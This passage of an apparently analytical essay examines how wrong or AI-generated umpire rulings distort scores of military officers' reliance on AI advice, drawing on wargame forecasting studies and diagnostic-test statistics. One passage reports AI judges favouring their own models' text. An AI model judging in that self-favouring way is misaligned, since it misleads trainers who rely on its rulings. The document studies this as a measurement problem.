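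Reviewers also complained about the small number of participants. Armstrong replied that a survey needs only five to 20 experts, and Green had 21 game theorists. The small number of conflicts is more worrying. Armstrong recalculated the results without each of the five remaining conflicts in turn. Role-players' errors were still 42% to 54% lower than the game theorists', so no single conflict was responsible for the difference. In the 2005 data, role-players did better on all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good.

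These calculations can't show that the eight conflicts are typical. Green concedes that he needed conflicts with readily available information and may have unintentionally chosen ones that don't suit game theory. For six of the eight, the list of options dates from after the conflict ended. There is also no evidence that the game theorists built formal models, so he tested their judgement more than he tested game theory.

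Armstrong was not a neutral judge of Green's paper. Much of the role-play data came from Armstrong's own earlier studies, and he had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), a reply to his critics, Green argued that their concerns did not undermine his conclusion, but he wanted advocates of game theory to repeat the research. As of 2005, he had found no comparable studies except his own and Armstrong's.

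His thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, covers two other approaches. Experts without a formal method were right about one time in three. People who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, better than the game theorists but well below role-play.

Even when the outcome of a conflict is known, someone may have to judge which answer was correct. This matters for anyone who hopes that history will supply undisputed answers, for instance by using disguised history as training material. Green told five raters what had happened in each of eight conflicts and asked them to score how well each option matched it, from zero to ten. For three of the conflicts, including the nurses and the Euphrates, no option received a median score of ten. Green also changed his own judgment of one option in the supermarket case from right to half right, which lowered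 the game theorists' score on that conflict from 31% to 23%.

### A game played just before the invasion of Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame about the first days of such an invasion. In *The Wargame Before the War*, written for War on the Rocks about five days into the war, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with actual events. One of the three had run the game, and the other two had played Russian and Ukrainian forces.

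| | In the game | In the war, as the designers saw it around day five |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the east | A tank army heads for the bend in the Dnieper, passing north of Kharkiv | Apparently the same |
| Attack in the south | The fastest Russian advance, out of Crimea | Also the fastest, though it turned towards Mariupol for a time |
| Kyiv | The northern defences are under pressure but hold | The advance has stalled some miles north of the city |
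| Ukrainian air force | Almost wiped out by day three | Still flying more than 30 sorties a day |
| Start of the main ground attack | After several days of air and missile strikes | At the same time as the strikes |
| Kharkiv | Ukrainian brigades leave the city to counterattack, and one is destroyed | The defenders stay in the city and hold it |

The similarities are impressive, but many of them come from the players' decisions, not the umpires' rulings. Players chose the routes of attack, and the Russian side held back much of its firepower in the hope of a quick surrender. The designers believed that Moscow had reasoned the same way. This fits Green's finding that people who act out a conflict can be good at anticipating decisions, but it is weaker evidence that umpires know what those decisions will achieve.

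The clearest mismatch between a ruling and the real war concerns Ukraine's air force. Lacey and colleagues explain it by saying that Russia aimed every strike in the game's opening phase at Ukraine's aircraft and air defences, while its real strikes hit a wider range of targets. If so, the umpires ruled on a plan that Russia never carried out, and their ruling could have been correct for that plan.

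But the umpires may also have overestimated the Russian forces. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, report discussions among RAND researchers who had run wargames involving Russia over the previous eight years. The researchers concluded that the Russian force in Ukraine was more poorly equipped and less well trained than expected, and had supply problems from very early on. The comparison is indirect, because most of their games concerned an attack on the Baltic states and assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Still, if Russian pilots and planners were worse than umpires generally believed, the Ukrainian air force might have survived even if Russia had used the plan from the game. We can't tell from the war which explanation is right, because Russia tried only one plan.

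The Russian players wanted to bomb for longer before sending in their ground forces, but the game had only four days. With more time, the game's result would have been further from what later happened.

The designers were also generous in counting matches. They list two major differences between the game and the war in movements on the ground, but say the players had discussed both. They write that nearly everything in the war so far either happened in the game or came up in discussion. A group that discusses enough possibilities will probably mention the one that happens. Rubel would not count such discussion as a result of the game. A trainer couldn't either, because an officer's score depends on what the umpire ruled.

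The game also had no comparison group. The designers contrast their own lack of surprise with the astonishment of television experts, but they give no forecasts made before the invasion by people who hadn't played. Someone with a map of the Russian troops around Ukraine might have predicted the same attack routes.

The team later continued the game over a simulated year and described it in *Wargaming a Long War* (2022), published by West Point's Modern War Institute. They had planned to simulate a Ukrainian insurgency next, but Ukraine's front line was still intact, so they continued the conventional war. In the game, Russian losses approached the size of the force that had gathered around Ukraine at the start. The real war was also long, but the losses in the game depended on assumptions such as one drone in ten destroying a vehicle each day, which came to 150 vehicles a month. The designers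 thought this rate was probably far too low.

### Why comparisons are rare and hard to read

A war happens only once, and a wargame's result is often just one of several that the umpires thought possible. Armstrong gives an example from a negotiation over journal royalties. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. The parties cancelled it. A simple score would mark both methods wrong because both made agreement the likelier outcome. But role-play gave cancellation three and a half times the probability that unaided judgement did. Armstrong argues that a 42% risk was reason enough to take precautions, although a single cancellation can't show whether 42% was about right.

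A result can also match events for the wrong reason. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval officers played through their plan in a wargame. Dice rolls determined that American bombers from the island sank a carrier, but the umpires returned it to play. Japan went on to lose four carriers in the battle, so historians have often told this as a story of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires because the bombers flew level and had rarely hit ships. He thinks the planners' real mistake was ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers were waiting in ambush, as they were.

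When people act on a wargame's result, they may change the plan, and then nobody finds out whether the original would have failed. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly showed that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands along the way. The US Navy eventually gave up the plan to sail there directly, so the war never tested it. A similar problem may apply to RAND's Baltic games of 2014 and 2015. In *Preparing for War*, Regnier discusses them together with NATO's later decision to send troops to the Baltic states and Poland, and argues that some wargames help to legitimise such preparations. If Russia never attacks, the games could have been wrong about the danger, or the troops could have deterred an attack.

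Finally, people are more likely to retell the games that came true. Green opens his 2002 paper with a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played their competitors in a new market. They found the result so implausible that they ignored it, and a manager later told Green that it had foretold the future, "to our cost". An executive whose role-play had been wrong would have had little reason to mention it. The RAND review is an exception because it examines why the games and the war differed. A fair success rate would require a list of games and their rulings, written down before the events and including those that turned out wrong.

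## What does a wrong ruling do to a reliance score?

There seems to be no published list of wargame rulings checked against later events, so a trainer can't look up how often umpires are wrong. But a trainer can calculate how a given share of wrong rulings would change an officer's score. The effect depends as much on which rulings are wrong as on how many. Random errors make the differences between officers harder to see. If the umpire makes the same errors as the AI adviser, the most gullible officer can even get the same score as the most discerning one.

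Medical researchers have a similar problem because they often have to judge a new test against an older one, the reference standard, which sometimes misses the disease. The same arithmetic applies to wargames if we treat the ruling as the older test and the officer as the new one.

### Random errors

Suppose an officer makes the right reliance decision on a share q of all items, and the umpire rules wrongly on a share e, with no connection between the two. The officer can earn a good mark in two ways. Either the decision and the ruling are both right, which has probability q(1 − e), or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)e. The expected score is the sum:

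s = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

With a ruling error rate of 15%, an officer who is right 90% of the time scores 78%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 64%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. A perfect officer scores only 85%. Better officers still score higher on average as long as the error rate is below 50%.

A smaller gap takes more items to detect. For an 80% chance of telling the two officers apart at the usual 5% significance level, a trainer whose rulings are all correct needs about 59 items from each officer. With 15% of rulings wrong, the trainer needs about 161, or 2.7 times as many. The smaller gap alone roughly doubles the number, and the rest of the increase comes from scores closer to 50% varying more by chance. The staff-college wargame ran nine turns a day, so if each turn brought one piece of advice, the trainer would need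 18 days of play instead of seven.

Wrong rulings do more harm to feedback on single decisions. An officer who is right on 90 of 100 decisions can expect 22 bad marks, 13 or 14 of them for sound decisions. An officer who is right on 70 can expect 36 bad marks, only 10 or 11 of them for sound decisions. Better officers can learn less from being told they were wrong, because a larger share of their bad marks are the umpire's mistakes, and for a perfect officer all of them are.

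A wrong ruling also mislabels how the officer relied on the advice. An officer who accepted good advice is scored as over-relying if the umpire wrongly rules against it, and an officer who overrode bad advice is scored as under-relying if the umpire wrongly rules in its favour.

### Correcting the score

A trainer who knows the error rate can solve the equation for q:

q = (s − e) / (1 − 2e).

This formula turns 78% back into 90%, but the trainer has to know e. If e is actually 15% and the trainer assumes 10%, the formula gives 85%. If the trainer assumes 20%, it gives 97%, and at 25% it gives 106%, which is impossible.

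The correction doesn't recover the information lost to wrong rulings, so the score is still less precise. On 50 items, the corrected estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, compared with about eight if every ruling had been right. The correction also applies only to the total, so the trainer still can't tell which of the officer's bad marks were undeserved.

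Medical statisticians use more general versions of this formula, because a reference standard may miss sick people at one rate and raise false alarms at another. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two of these versions in simulations. Staquet and colleagues' method recovered the true accuracy when the reference standard's error rates were known and its mistakes were unrelated to the new test's, but Brenner's method did not. The paper recommends a sample of more than 200 when the new test is better than the reference standard. A trainer is in that position when the best officers know more than the umpire.

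They also tried both methods on real data from a study comparing a cell test for abnormal tissue with a biopsy. Uncorrected, the cell test seemed to detect 65% of cases. Staquet's method raised this to 89%, while Brenner's lowered it to 50%. Both methods used the same patients and the same error rates for the biopsy. The simulations support the 89% figure, but only if the cell test's mistakes were unrelated to the biopsy's.

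The biopsy's error rates came from an earlier study, but a trainer has no comparable study of an umpire. Some statistical models are meant to estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several tests, but they generally need "strong and unverifiable assumptions", according to *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (2018).

### Why override scores suffer most

A reliance course exists partly to teach officers to catch bad advice, so a trainer will want a separate score for the items where the AI was wrong. Ruling errors distort this score far more than the total score.

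Suppose the AI's advice is right on 90 of 100 items, and the umpire misjudges 10% of the good recommendations and 10% of the bad ones. The umpire then rules "AI wrong" on 18 items, of which nine were good recommendations and nine were bad. A perfect officer, who accepts every good recommendation and overrides every bad one, scores 50% on those 18 items and 90% on all 100.

The override score gets worse as the adviser improves, even though the umpire's error rate stays at 10% throughout the table.

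| Wrong recommendations per 100 | Ruled wrong | Truly wrong among those | Perfect officer's score on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 20 | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | 14 | 4.5 | 32% |

With an adviser that was right 97% of the time, the perfect officer's override score would be about 22%. A trainer who trusted this score would conclude that the officer accepts most of the bad advice, and would teach the officer to be more sceptical. But the officer already overrides all the bad advice, so could respond only by overriding good advice.

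Doctors face the same problem with acute kidney injury, which they have long diagnosed from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. Waikar, Betensky and colleagues (2012) point out in *Imperfect Gold Standards for Kidney Injury Biomarker Evaluation* that a perfect new marker of kidney damage could look inaccurate when creatinine is the standard, because creatinine doesn't reveal all kidney damage. Dr Parikh, quoted in CAP Today, made the more general point that a new test can't look better than the existing one when the existing one counts as the truth, and that some of the new test's apparent false alarms may be improvements.

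Real data show the same effect. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* reanalysed five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, in 623 patient samples, about 10% of them infected. One of the five tests, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, had been the reference standard, but it missed some infections. The other four all looked less accurate when judged against it than the reanalysis estimated.

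A wrong standard can also distort one measure more than another. *MetaBayesDTA* reanalysed IQCODE, a questionnaire used to screen for dementia, and estimated that assuming a perfect standard had understated the share of sick people the questionnaire detects by about 3% and the share of healthy people it clears by about 11%. These estimates came from a model that assumed unrelated errors, not from a direct check against the truth.

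Parikh's group could get around this problem by following patients who tested positive only on the newer markers and seeing how they fared in the years after surgery. Researchers can't do this with a wargame, because its brigade has no outcomes after the game ends.

Correction formulas are also least reliable when bad advice is rare. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that Staquet's method can return impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the disease. In one simulation with 1% of patients sick, the average estimate of a share, which can't exceed one, was in the trillions.

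Correcting a small set of rulings for the umpire's error rate can give an impossible result. Suppose five of 100 recommendations are wrong and the umpire errs on 10% of items. On average, the umpire will rule against 14 recommendations, and the correction (14 − 10) / 0.8 gives the right answer of five. But about 6% of the time, the umpire will by chance rule against nine or fewer, and the formula will give a negative number of wrong recommendations.

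### When the umpire repeats the adviser's mistakes

The previous calculations assumed that the umpire's errors were independent of the adviser's. Now suppose the advice is wrong on 20 of 100 items, and the umpire repeats 10 of those mistakes and makes no others. The ruling error rate is again 10%.

The umpire wrongly rules that ten of the 20 bad recommendations were good. An officer who correctly accepts the 80 good recommendations and overrides all 20 bad ones therefore scores 90, because the umpire marks ten of the overrides as mistakes. An officer who accepts all 100 recommendations also scores 90, getting 80 marks for the good ones and ten for the bad ones the umpire misjudged.

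| Officer | True score | Score with 10 random errors | Score with 10 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Accepts all good advice and catches 10 of the 20 mistakes | 90 | 82 | 80 to 100 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 74 | 90 |

The middle officer's score depends on which ten mistakes he catches. If they are the ten that the umpire also recognises, he scores 100, ten points more than the officer who catches all 20. A trainer would treat him as the model student, although he has learned to miss the same mistakes as the umpire.

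If the umpire repeats more than half of the adviser's mistakes and makes no others, an officer who accepts all the advice will outscore one who accepts only the correct advice. This threshold of one half doesn't depend on how often the advice is wrong.

The override score is perfect despite the umpire's errors, because all ten of the recommendations the umpire rules against really are wrong and the perfect officer overrides every one. The errors lower the officer's score on the 90 items ruled "AI right", where the officer seems to reject good advice 11% of the time. The same officer who looked too trusting when the errors were random therefore looks too suspicious when they are shared.

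Correcting the total doesn't help either. The formula gives (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 100%, for both officers, so the officer who accepts everything gets a perfect score. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations. Both methods failed when the new test and the reference standard tended to err on the same patients, unless that tendency was weak.

An example from typhoid research happens to match these numbers. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) assumes that 20 of 100 patients have typhoid and that blood culture, the usual reference standard, detects half of them and never raises a false alarm. On those assumptions, a perfect new test would appear to raise ten false alarms and would agree with blood culture on 90 patients. A doctor who declared everyone healthy would also agree with blood culture on 90 patients.

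Storey and colleagues also consider a new test that detects 80% of cases. If its misses were unrelated to those of blood culture, scoring it against blood culture would give the correct figure of 80%. But if it detected every case that blood culture detects, it would score 100% while missing a fifth of all cases. They think the misses are probably related, because the tests rely on related biological signs. In the 16 real comparisons they pooled, tests based on genetic material detected 96% of the cases that blood culture had found. That figure is weak evidence of how well those tests detect the roughly half of cases that blood culture misses.

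*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reaches the same conclusion for classifiers in general. Errors in the reference data that are unrelated to the classifier's own errors commonly make the classifier look worse than it is, and strongly related errors make it look better. The paper adds that researchers often can't assume the errors are unrelated, especially when the classifier and the reference are based on the same process.

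An AI umpire built on the adviser's own model would be an extreme case. Epstein cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own text, and the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. His experiment avoided the problem by scripting the players, so no AI ruled on the play of a model from its own developer. A reliance course needs an adviser, so its trainer can't avoid the problem that way.

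A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. Under the free method, Opus 5 gave the same result on about 84% of actions when it ruled a second time. Suppose a model advised an officer, then umpired the same questions and agreed with its own advice 84% of the time, whether or not the advice was right. An officer who accepted every recommendation would score 84, because the score would be the rate at which the umpire agreed with the adviser. If 80 of the 100 recommendations were right, an officer who accepted only those 80 would score about 70. Advising and umpiring are different tasks, and an umpire also hears the arguments against a plan, so the real rate of agreement could be much lower.

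Using another developer's model should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Epstein notes that the models on his panel came from four developers but all ran through one serving route, so a fault there could have affected all of them.

The scores can also be more or less misleading depending on which officers the trainer compares. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two medical tests and found that an imperfect standard often distorted the difference in their accuracy only slightly. The distortion was strong when one test shared the standard's errors and the other didn't. By analogy, a trainer could have some confidence in a comparison between two officers who both judge the ground for themselves. Comparing one of them with an officer who follows the AI would be much riskier.

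Reviewing only the items where the officer and the umpire disagree would correct some of the errors that the umpire shares with the AI but miss others. Medical researchers call this method discrepant resolution. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, described it as inadequate on its own. In the example, a flawless review would reverse all ten of the perfect officer's bad marks and raise the score to 100. The other officer would keep a score of 90 instead of 80, because nobody would review the ten bad AI recommendations that both that officer and the umpire accepted.

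### Luck, and the crossing nobody tried

Even an umpire who makes no mistakes can produce a misleading score if the trainer judges a decision by one play of the game. Suppose the northern crossing has a true 70% chance of success and the southern one 50%. The umpire knows both figures and rolls a die. The right decision is to go north.

The game plays out only the crossing that the officer chooses. An officer who goes north gets a good mark 70% of the time, and one who goes south gets a good mark 50% of the time. If every item is like this one, an officer who makes the right decision on a share q of items has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.2q. The officers who are right 90% and 70% of the time then have expected scores of 68% and 64%. To tell them apart as reliably as before, the trainer would need about 2,200 items from each instead of 59.

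The score would also depend on how hard the rivers were to cross. If the two sites had success rates of 90% and 85%, an officer who picked the worse one would still get a good mark 85% of the time. If the rates were 30% and 10%, an officer who picked the better one would get a bad mark 70% of the time. Officers who play different scenarios are therefore hard to compare unless the trainer knows the odds at both sites.

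Playing both crossings once helps only a little, as with the dice in the matrix game. Only the northern crossing succeeds in 35% of pairs, and only the southern one in 15%. The other half are ties, which produce no verdict, and 30% of the verdicts favour the wrong site. The trainer would need about 570 verdicts for each officer, which means playing both crossings on roughly 1,150 items. This assumes that luck at one site is unrelated to luck at the other, and a storm that hit both would produce more ties.

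A computer that played each crossing 100 times would rank the southern site ahead less than 1% of the time, if its inputs were right.

### From repeat disagreement to a minimum error rate

A trainer who can't check rulings against the truth can at least have the umpire rule twice. Suppose every ruling has the same chance e of being wrong, and a mistake the first time makes a mistake the second time no more or less likely. Two rulings on a yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the repeat disagreement is

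f = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2.

The table applies this to the repeat disagreement Epstein measured in his AI umpires. The last column shows the highest score an officer who is right 90% of the time could expect if all the errors were random.

| Umpire and method | Repeat disagreement | Minimum error rate | 90% officer's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 1.5% | 89% |
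| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 3.1% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 7.3% | 84% |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 8.7% | 83% |

The minimum is slightly more than half of the repeat disagreement, because two wrong rulings on the same question agree with each other.

These are minimums partly because errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. An umpire might always be right on 68% of items and toss a coin on the other 32%. The repeat disagreement would then be about 16%, as it was for Opus 5 under the free method, but the error rate would also be about 16%, nearly twice the figure in the table. If the umpire is at least as likely to be right as wrong on every item, the error rate in that row is between 8.7% and 15.9%.

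An umpire's error rate can be higher than its repeat disagreement suggests if it makes some mistakes every time. An umpire who never considers mud will give the same wrong ruling in both runs, which adds to the error rate but not to the repeat disagreement. Suppose Opus 5 under the semi-rigid method also shared a consistent mistake with the adviser on one item in ten. Its error rate would be at least 11%, but its repeat disagreement would still be below 3%. So the umpire that looks most reliable in the table could be the worst one for scoring reliance.

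The conversion also assumes that each question has a true answer, and Epstein's games have none on record. His figures concern whether an action succeeded on a given roll, not which of two options was better, so they are only a rough guide for a reliance course.

Medical researchers make a similar use of disagreement. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* deals with cases where both the new test and the reference standard depend on experts' unreliable readings, such as readings of a scan. Ignoring the unreliability makes the test look less accurate than it is. The paper proposes a correction that uses kappa, a measure of how far experts agree beyond chance, and recommends having several experts interpret the same data to measure it. Having several umpires rule on the same moves would provide equivalent data for a wargame. But experts can also agree because they all make the same mistake, and then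 kappa would be high and the correction small despite the error.

### What the decision-theoretic framework needs

The framework of Guo and colleagues separates officers who rely on the AI too much or too little from those who rely on it at the wrong times. It does this by treating each item as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The state of an item is (y, y^H, y^AI), which are the true answer, the person's answer and the AI's answer. Under the scoring rule S, following the AI scores S(y^AI, y) and following one's own judgement scores S(y^H, y).

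A trainer therefore has to know one true answer, y, to score both recommendations against. The trainer also has to record the officer's own choice before the officer sees the advice, and collect enough items to estimate how often each side is right in each kind of situation. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues use to explain the method, 200 people judge 20 cases each, for 4,000 observations. Every case has a recorded outcome, which is whether the police arrested the defendant again.

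If a trainer uses the umpire's ruling as y, the framework still produces scores, but its ideal decision-maker becomes whoever best predicts the umpire. Random errors in the rulings do limited harm, because nobody can predict them from the map. The ideal decision-maker would still choose the site that is truly better, and would lose marks to the umpire's errors just as the officer does.

Errors that the umpire shares with the assistant are different because they can be predictable. If the umpire always overlooks mud, the ideal decision-maker will learn to send the brigade into it. Suppose an officer and the assistant disagree on 50 crossings, and the assistant is right on 40 of them. The appropriate level of reliance is then 80%, and a perfect officer follows the assistant on exactly those 40. If the umpire predictably repeats five of the assistant's ten mistakes, the measured appropriate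 level rises to 90%, and the framework would classify the perfect officer as under-relying.

How a trainer estimates the ideal also matters. In their main demonstrations, Guo and colleagues use an upper bound that assumes the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen every recorded outcome. If the umpire errs at random on 10% of the 50 crossings, that ideal would score 100% and the perfect officer 90%, so the officer would seem to have lost ten points through poor judgement. They also describe a lower bound that groups similar cases, which should reduce this problem.

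Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Because the LSAT has a firm answer key, Guo and colleagues could measure how much over-reliance hurt performance, and they found that it hurt very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, a problem that a general warning against the AI would not have solved. A trainer who used disputed rulings instead of the LSAT's answers couldn't be sure whether such a loss came from the officers' decisions or the umpire's.

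Guo and colleagues' framework offers a way to deal with luck. Like *In Search of Verifiability*, it judges a decision by what the person and the AI could each be expected to achieve, so an officer who chose a crossing with a 70% chance of success over one with a 50% chance would get credit even if the bridge sank. But Guo and colleagues estimate those chances from recorded true answers, which a wargame lacks.

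The umpire's odds for each crossing let a reliance score weight a mistake by how much it lowers the chance of success. Choosing a crossing with a 58% chance over one with a 60% chance loses two percentage points, while choosing a 20% crossing over a 90% one loses 70. A right-or-wrong score counts these two mistakes equally. Umpires probably err most often on close calls, so weighting mistakes this way would make many of their errors nearly harmless. It would not help if the umpire and the assistant both mistook a muddy bank for solid ground, because the umpire's odds for that crossing could be wrong by 70 points.

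## Can an answer fixed in advance replace the umpire?

A fixed-answer scenario needs no umpire after play, but it works only for questions that can be answered in advance. Designers can get that answer in several ways, though each leaves something out.

| Kind of scenario | What settles the answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | The scenario's own documents | Anything the documents don't cover, such as the enemy's reaction |
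| Puzzle with a built-in solution | The story the designers wrote | Problems that the available evidence can't solve |
| Simulated world | The saved state of a computer program | Ways in which the real world differs from the program |
| Disguised history | The record of what happened | The option that nobody tried |
| Situational judgement test or school solution | Agreement among experts | Whether the experts are right |

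### A planted error, from key to score

The firmest answers come from errors that a designer plants in the advice and that an officer can find by checking the documents. Suppose the officer at the river receives four documents (the figures are invented):

- The order requires the whole brigade, including its tanks, to cross at one site by dawn.
- The terrain report gives the width of the river as 35 metres at the northern site and 28 metres at the southern one.
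- The bridging table gives the load class, a number for the heaviest vehicle a bridge can carry. It is 80 for gaps of up to 30 metres and 50 for gaps of up to 40 metres.
- The vehicle list puts the tanks in class 70.

The assistant recommends the northern site because it is closer and "the bridge will be class 80", but that figure comes from the wrong row of the table. A 35-metre bridge is only class 50, so the tanks can't use it. The southern bridge will carry them, so the officer should override the advice.

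The designer prepares and scores the item as follows.

1. The designer works out the right site from the documents, then writes advice that contains one false figure.
2. The key records the answer and the lines that prove it: override, because the gap is 35 metres, the bridge is class 50 and the tanks are class 70.
3. An engineer who hasn't seen the key works through the documents. The engineer may object that armies sometimes let an overweight vehicle creep across a bridge on its own. The designer then adds a line to the order that forbids this.
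4. The designer writes a twin of the item with the two widths swapped. The same advice is now right, so officers can't recognise the bad version by its wording.
5. The officer picks a site, reads the advice, makes a final choice and gives a reason.

If the officer first picks the southern site and keeps to it, the decision counts towards relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which an officer whose first choice was right resists wrong advice. The officer's reason needs a separate mark, since an officer who overrides the advice because the northern bank looks muddy has made the right decision but missed the error.

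The key also has to distinguish a false statement from a wrong recommendation. If the brigade had only class 30 trucks, the assistant's figure would still be false, but the northern site would be the better choice. An officer who noticed the mistake and went south would be under-relying on the advice.

Keys can contain mistakes too, particularly for items meant to be free of errors, because the designer may have missed one. The engineer in step 3 should therefore check those items as well. A person should also work out the key from the documents, because a language model that writes both the advice and the key could misread the same row in both.

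Once the key is sound, such items give a trainer everything an umpire struggles to provide. The documents decide the case for both sites, no die is involved, and a persuasive officer can't change the width of the river. They are also quick. At ten minutes an item, the 59 correctly scored items from the earlier comparison of two officers would take about ten hours, instead of seven days of play in a game like the staff college's. (How many of the items contain errors matters too, since trainees who find one in every second piece of advice will come to expect that.)

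Designers can plant only the errors they think of, and these may differ from the ones an assistant makes. A trainer could instead run the assistant on many scenarios, collect its mistakes and keep those that officers could catch by checking the documents. Officers would then practise on real errors, though still only on ones they could catch this way.

### Puzzles with a built-in solution

A puzzle makes people combine many pieces of information, and it has a definite solution because the designers wrote the story first. The International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust* describes ELICIT, a puzzle used by researchers who study military command. Participants have to find out who is planning a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. They receive short "factoids" over time, and nobody gets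 enough to solve it alone.

Alberts (2019) explains in *Introduction to ELICIT* that researchers place participants in an organisation that limits whom they can deal with directly and which websites they can use. Researchers can also vary the difficulty. They are mainly interested in organisations rather than individuals. Alberts and Vassiliou (2015) used experimental results in *The Quest for Key Information* to compare approaches to command. They found that more networked approaches shared more information across internal boundaries and could succeed in more complex missions, but that information-sharing policies could not make up for an approach that was otherwise wrong for the mission.

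ELICIT could be adapted fairly easily to score reliance. Its participants can be software agents, and the configuration files that Alberts lists include some for "non-human intelligent collaborators". A trainer could have one of these agents pass on a false conclusion about the target and record who adopts it. However, participants know that the factoids together contain an answer. They can sensibly keep asking colleagues until everything fits, whereas in a real operation the missing report may not exist.

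The VAST Challenge, an annual competition in visual data analysis, uses richer material. It poses invented problems with realistic data (Cook, Grinstein and Whiting, 2013, *The VAST Challenge*), and the organisers have moved from text to video and large network logs since the first competition in 2006. In the 2009 scenario, an embassy employee leaked information to a criminal organisation. PNNL, the US laboratory that made the data, reports in *IEEE VAST 2009 Challenge* that participants received badge and network records from the embassy, data on the organisation's social network, and video from nearby cameras. They had to identify the employee and work out how the organisation was structured.

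The employee's name is either right or wrong, but a diagram of a criminal organisation can be partly right, and so can the reasoning behind it, so people still judge the entries. Cook and colleagues report that the organisers treat them much like conference papers, with reviewers giving feedback and the best entries winning awards. The 2007 contest also had judges, although its data contained a known scenario with embedded threats, as *Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium Contest* explains. A trainer who wants to avoid rulings would have to ask only for the name.

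Researchers and software companies often use past challenges as benchmarks, according to the VAST Challenge organisers. That makes the challenges convenient, but it also means a language model may have been trained on them.

A trainer also has to score people against the answer, not against one another. In a game experiment by CNA, players recommended the places they thought most likely to contain launchers. Six teams of four each played six games, in different orders to control for practice. CNA wanted to know how well the players built a shared picture, so it measured how much their recommendations overlapped. Both communications and shared visual displays made a significant difference. Overlap makes sense as a measure for a study of teamwork, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because all four players can agree on a place with no launchers.

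### Simulated worlds

Solving a puzzle doesn't show what would have happened if the officer had made a different decision. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, studied that question in a programme called FOCUS, which dealt with counterfactual forecasts, or statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. An umpire makes such a forecast when ruling on the crossing that nobody tried. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that little research had measured how accurate these forecasts are, and that there was correspondingly little evidence that organisations usually draw the right lessons from their past.

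IARPA's FOCUS program had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, because nobody can rerun history. One tournament used the strategy game Civilization 5 and was open to the public, according to podcast notes from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. IARPA states that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, and none seem to be public.

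Two benchmarks from 2026 show in more detail how such a world can produce answers. Both use Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers can also copy the saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and play on from there. For the river crossing, the computer would save the game just before the decision and continue it once from each site.

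These answers are firm because the questions concern only what happens in Freeciv, where the program's result is correct by definition. A combat model's answers are firm for a different reason, and they can be wrong about real combat.

A single result can still be due to luck. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, continued games from the same saved state with different random seeds and found that outcomes remained uncertain even for someone who knew the full state. Reloading or editing a game can also change how it uses its random numbers, so some of the difference between two versions is not caused by the edit. *CivWorldBench* scores predictions of an edit's effect on a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is the score for predicting no effect. Li, Yu and colleagues estimate that someone who knew everything except the future random draws would score only 0.39. Lee and colleagues suggest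 running the same starting point many times and comparing each forecast with how often the event occurs.

Some recorded facts are also impossible to work out from the evidence. Li and colleagues ask forecasters to rank civilisations by traits such as aggression. In the standard version of Freeciv, several traits had little or no effect on how a civilisation behaved, so the researchers had to change the program. Otherwise they would have marked forecasters down for missing aggression that was recorded in a file but never showed in play. Even with the changes, the best attainable score is about 0.66 for ranking traits, compared with 0.93 for working out hidden rules such as how fast cities grow (the baseline is 0 for both). An officer should lose marks only for missing something the evidence revealed, so a designer has to check that each recorded answer is both true and possible to work out.

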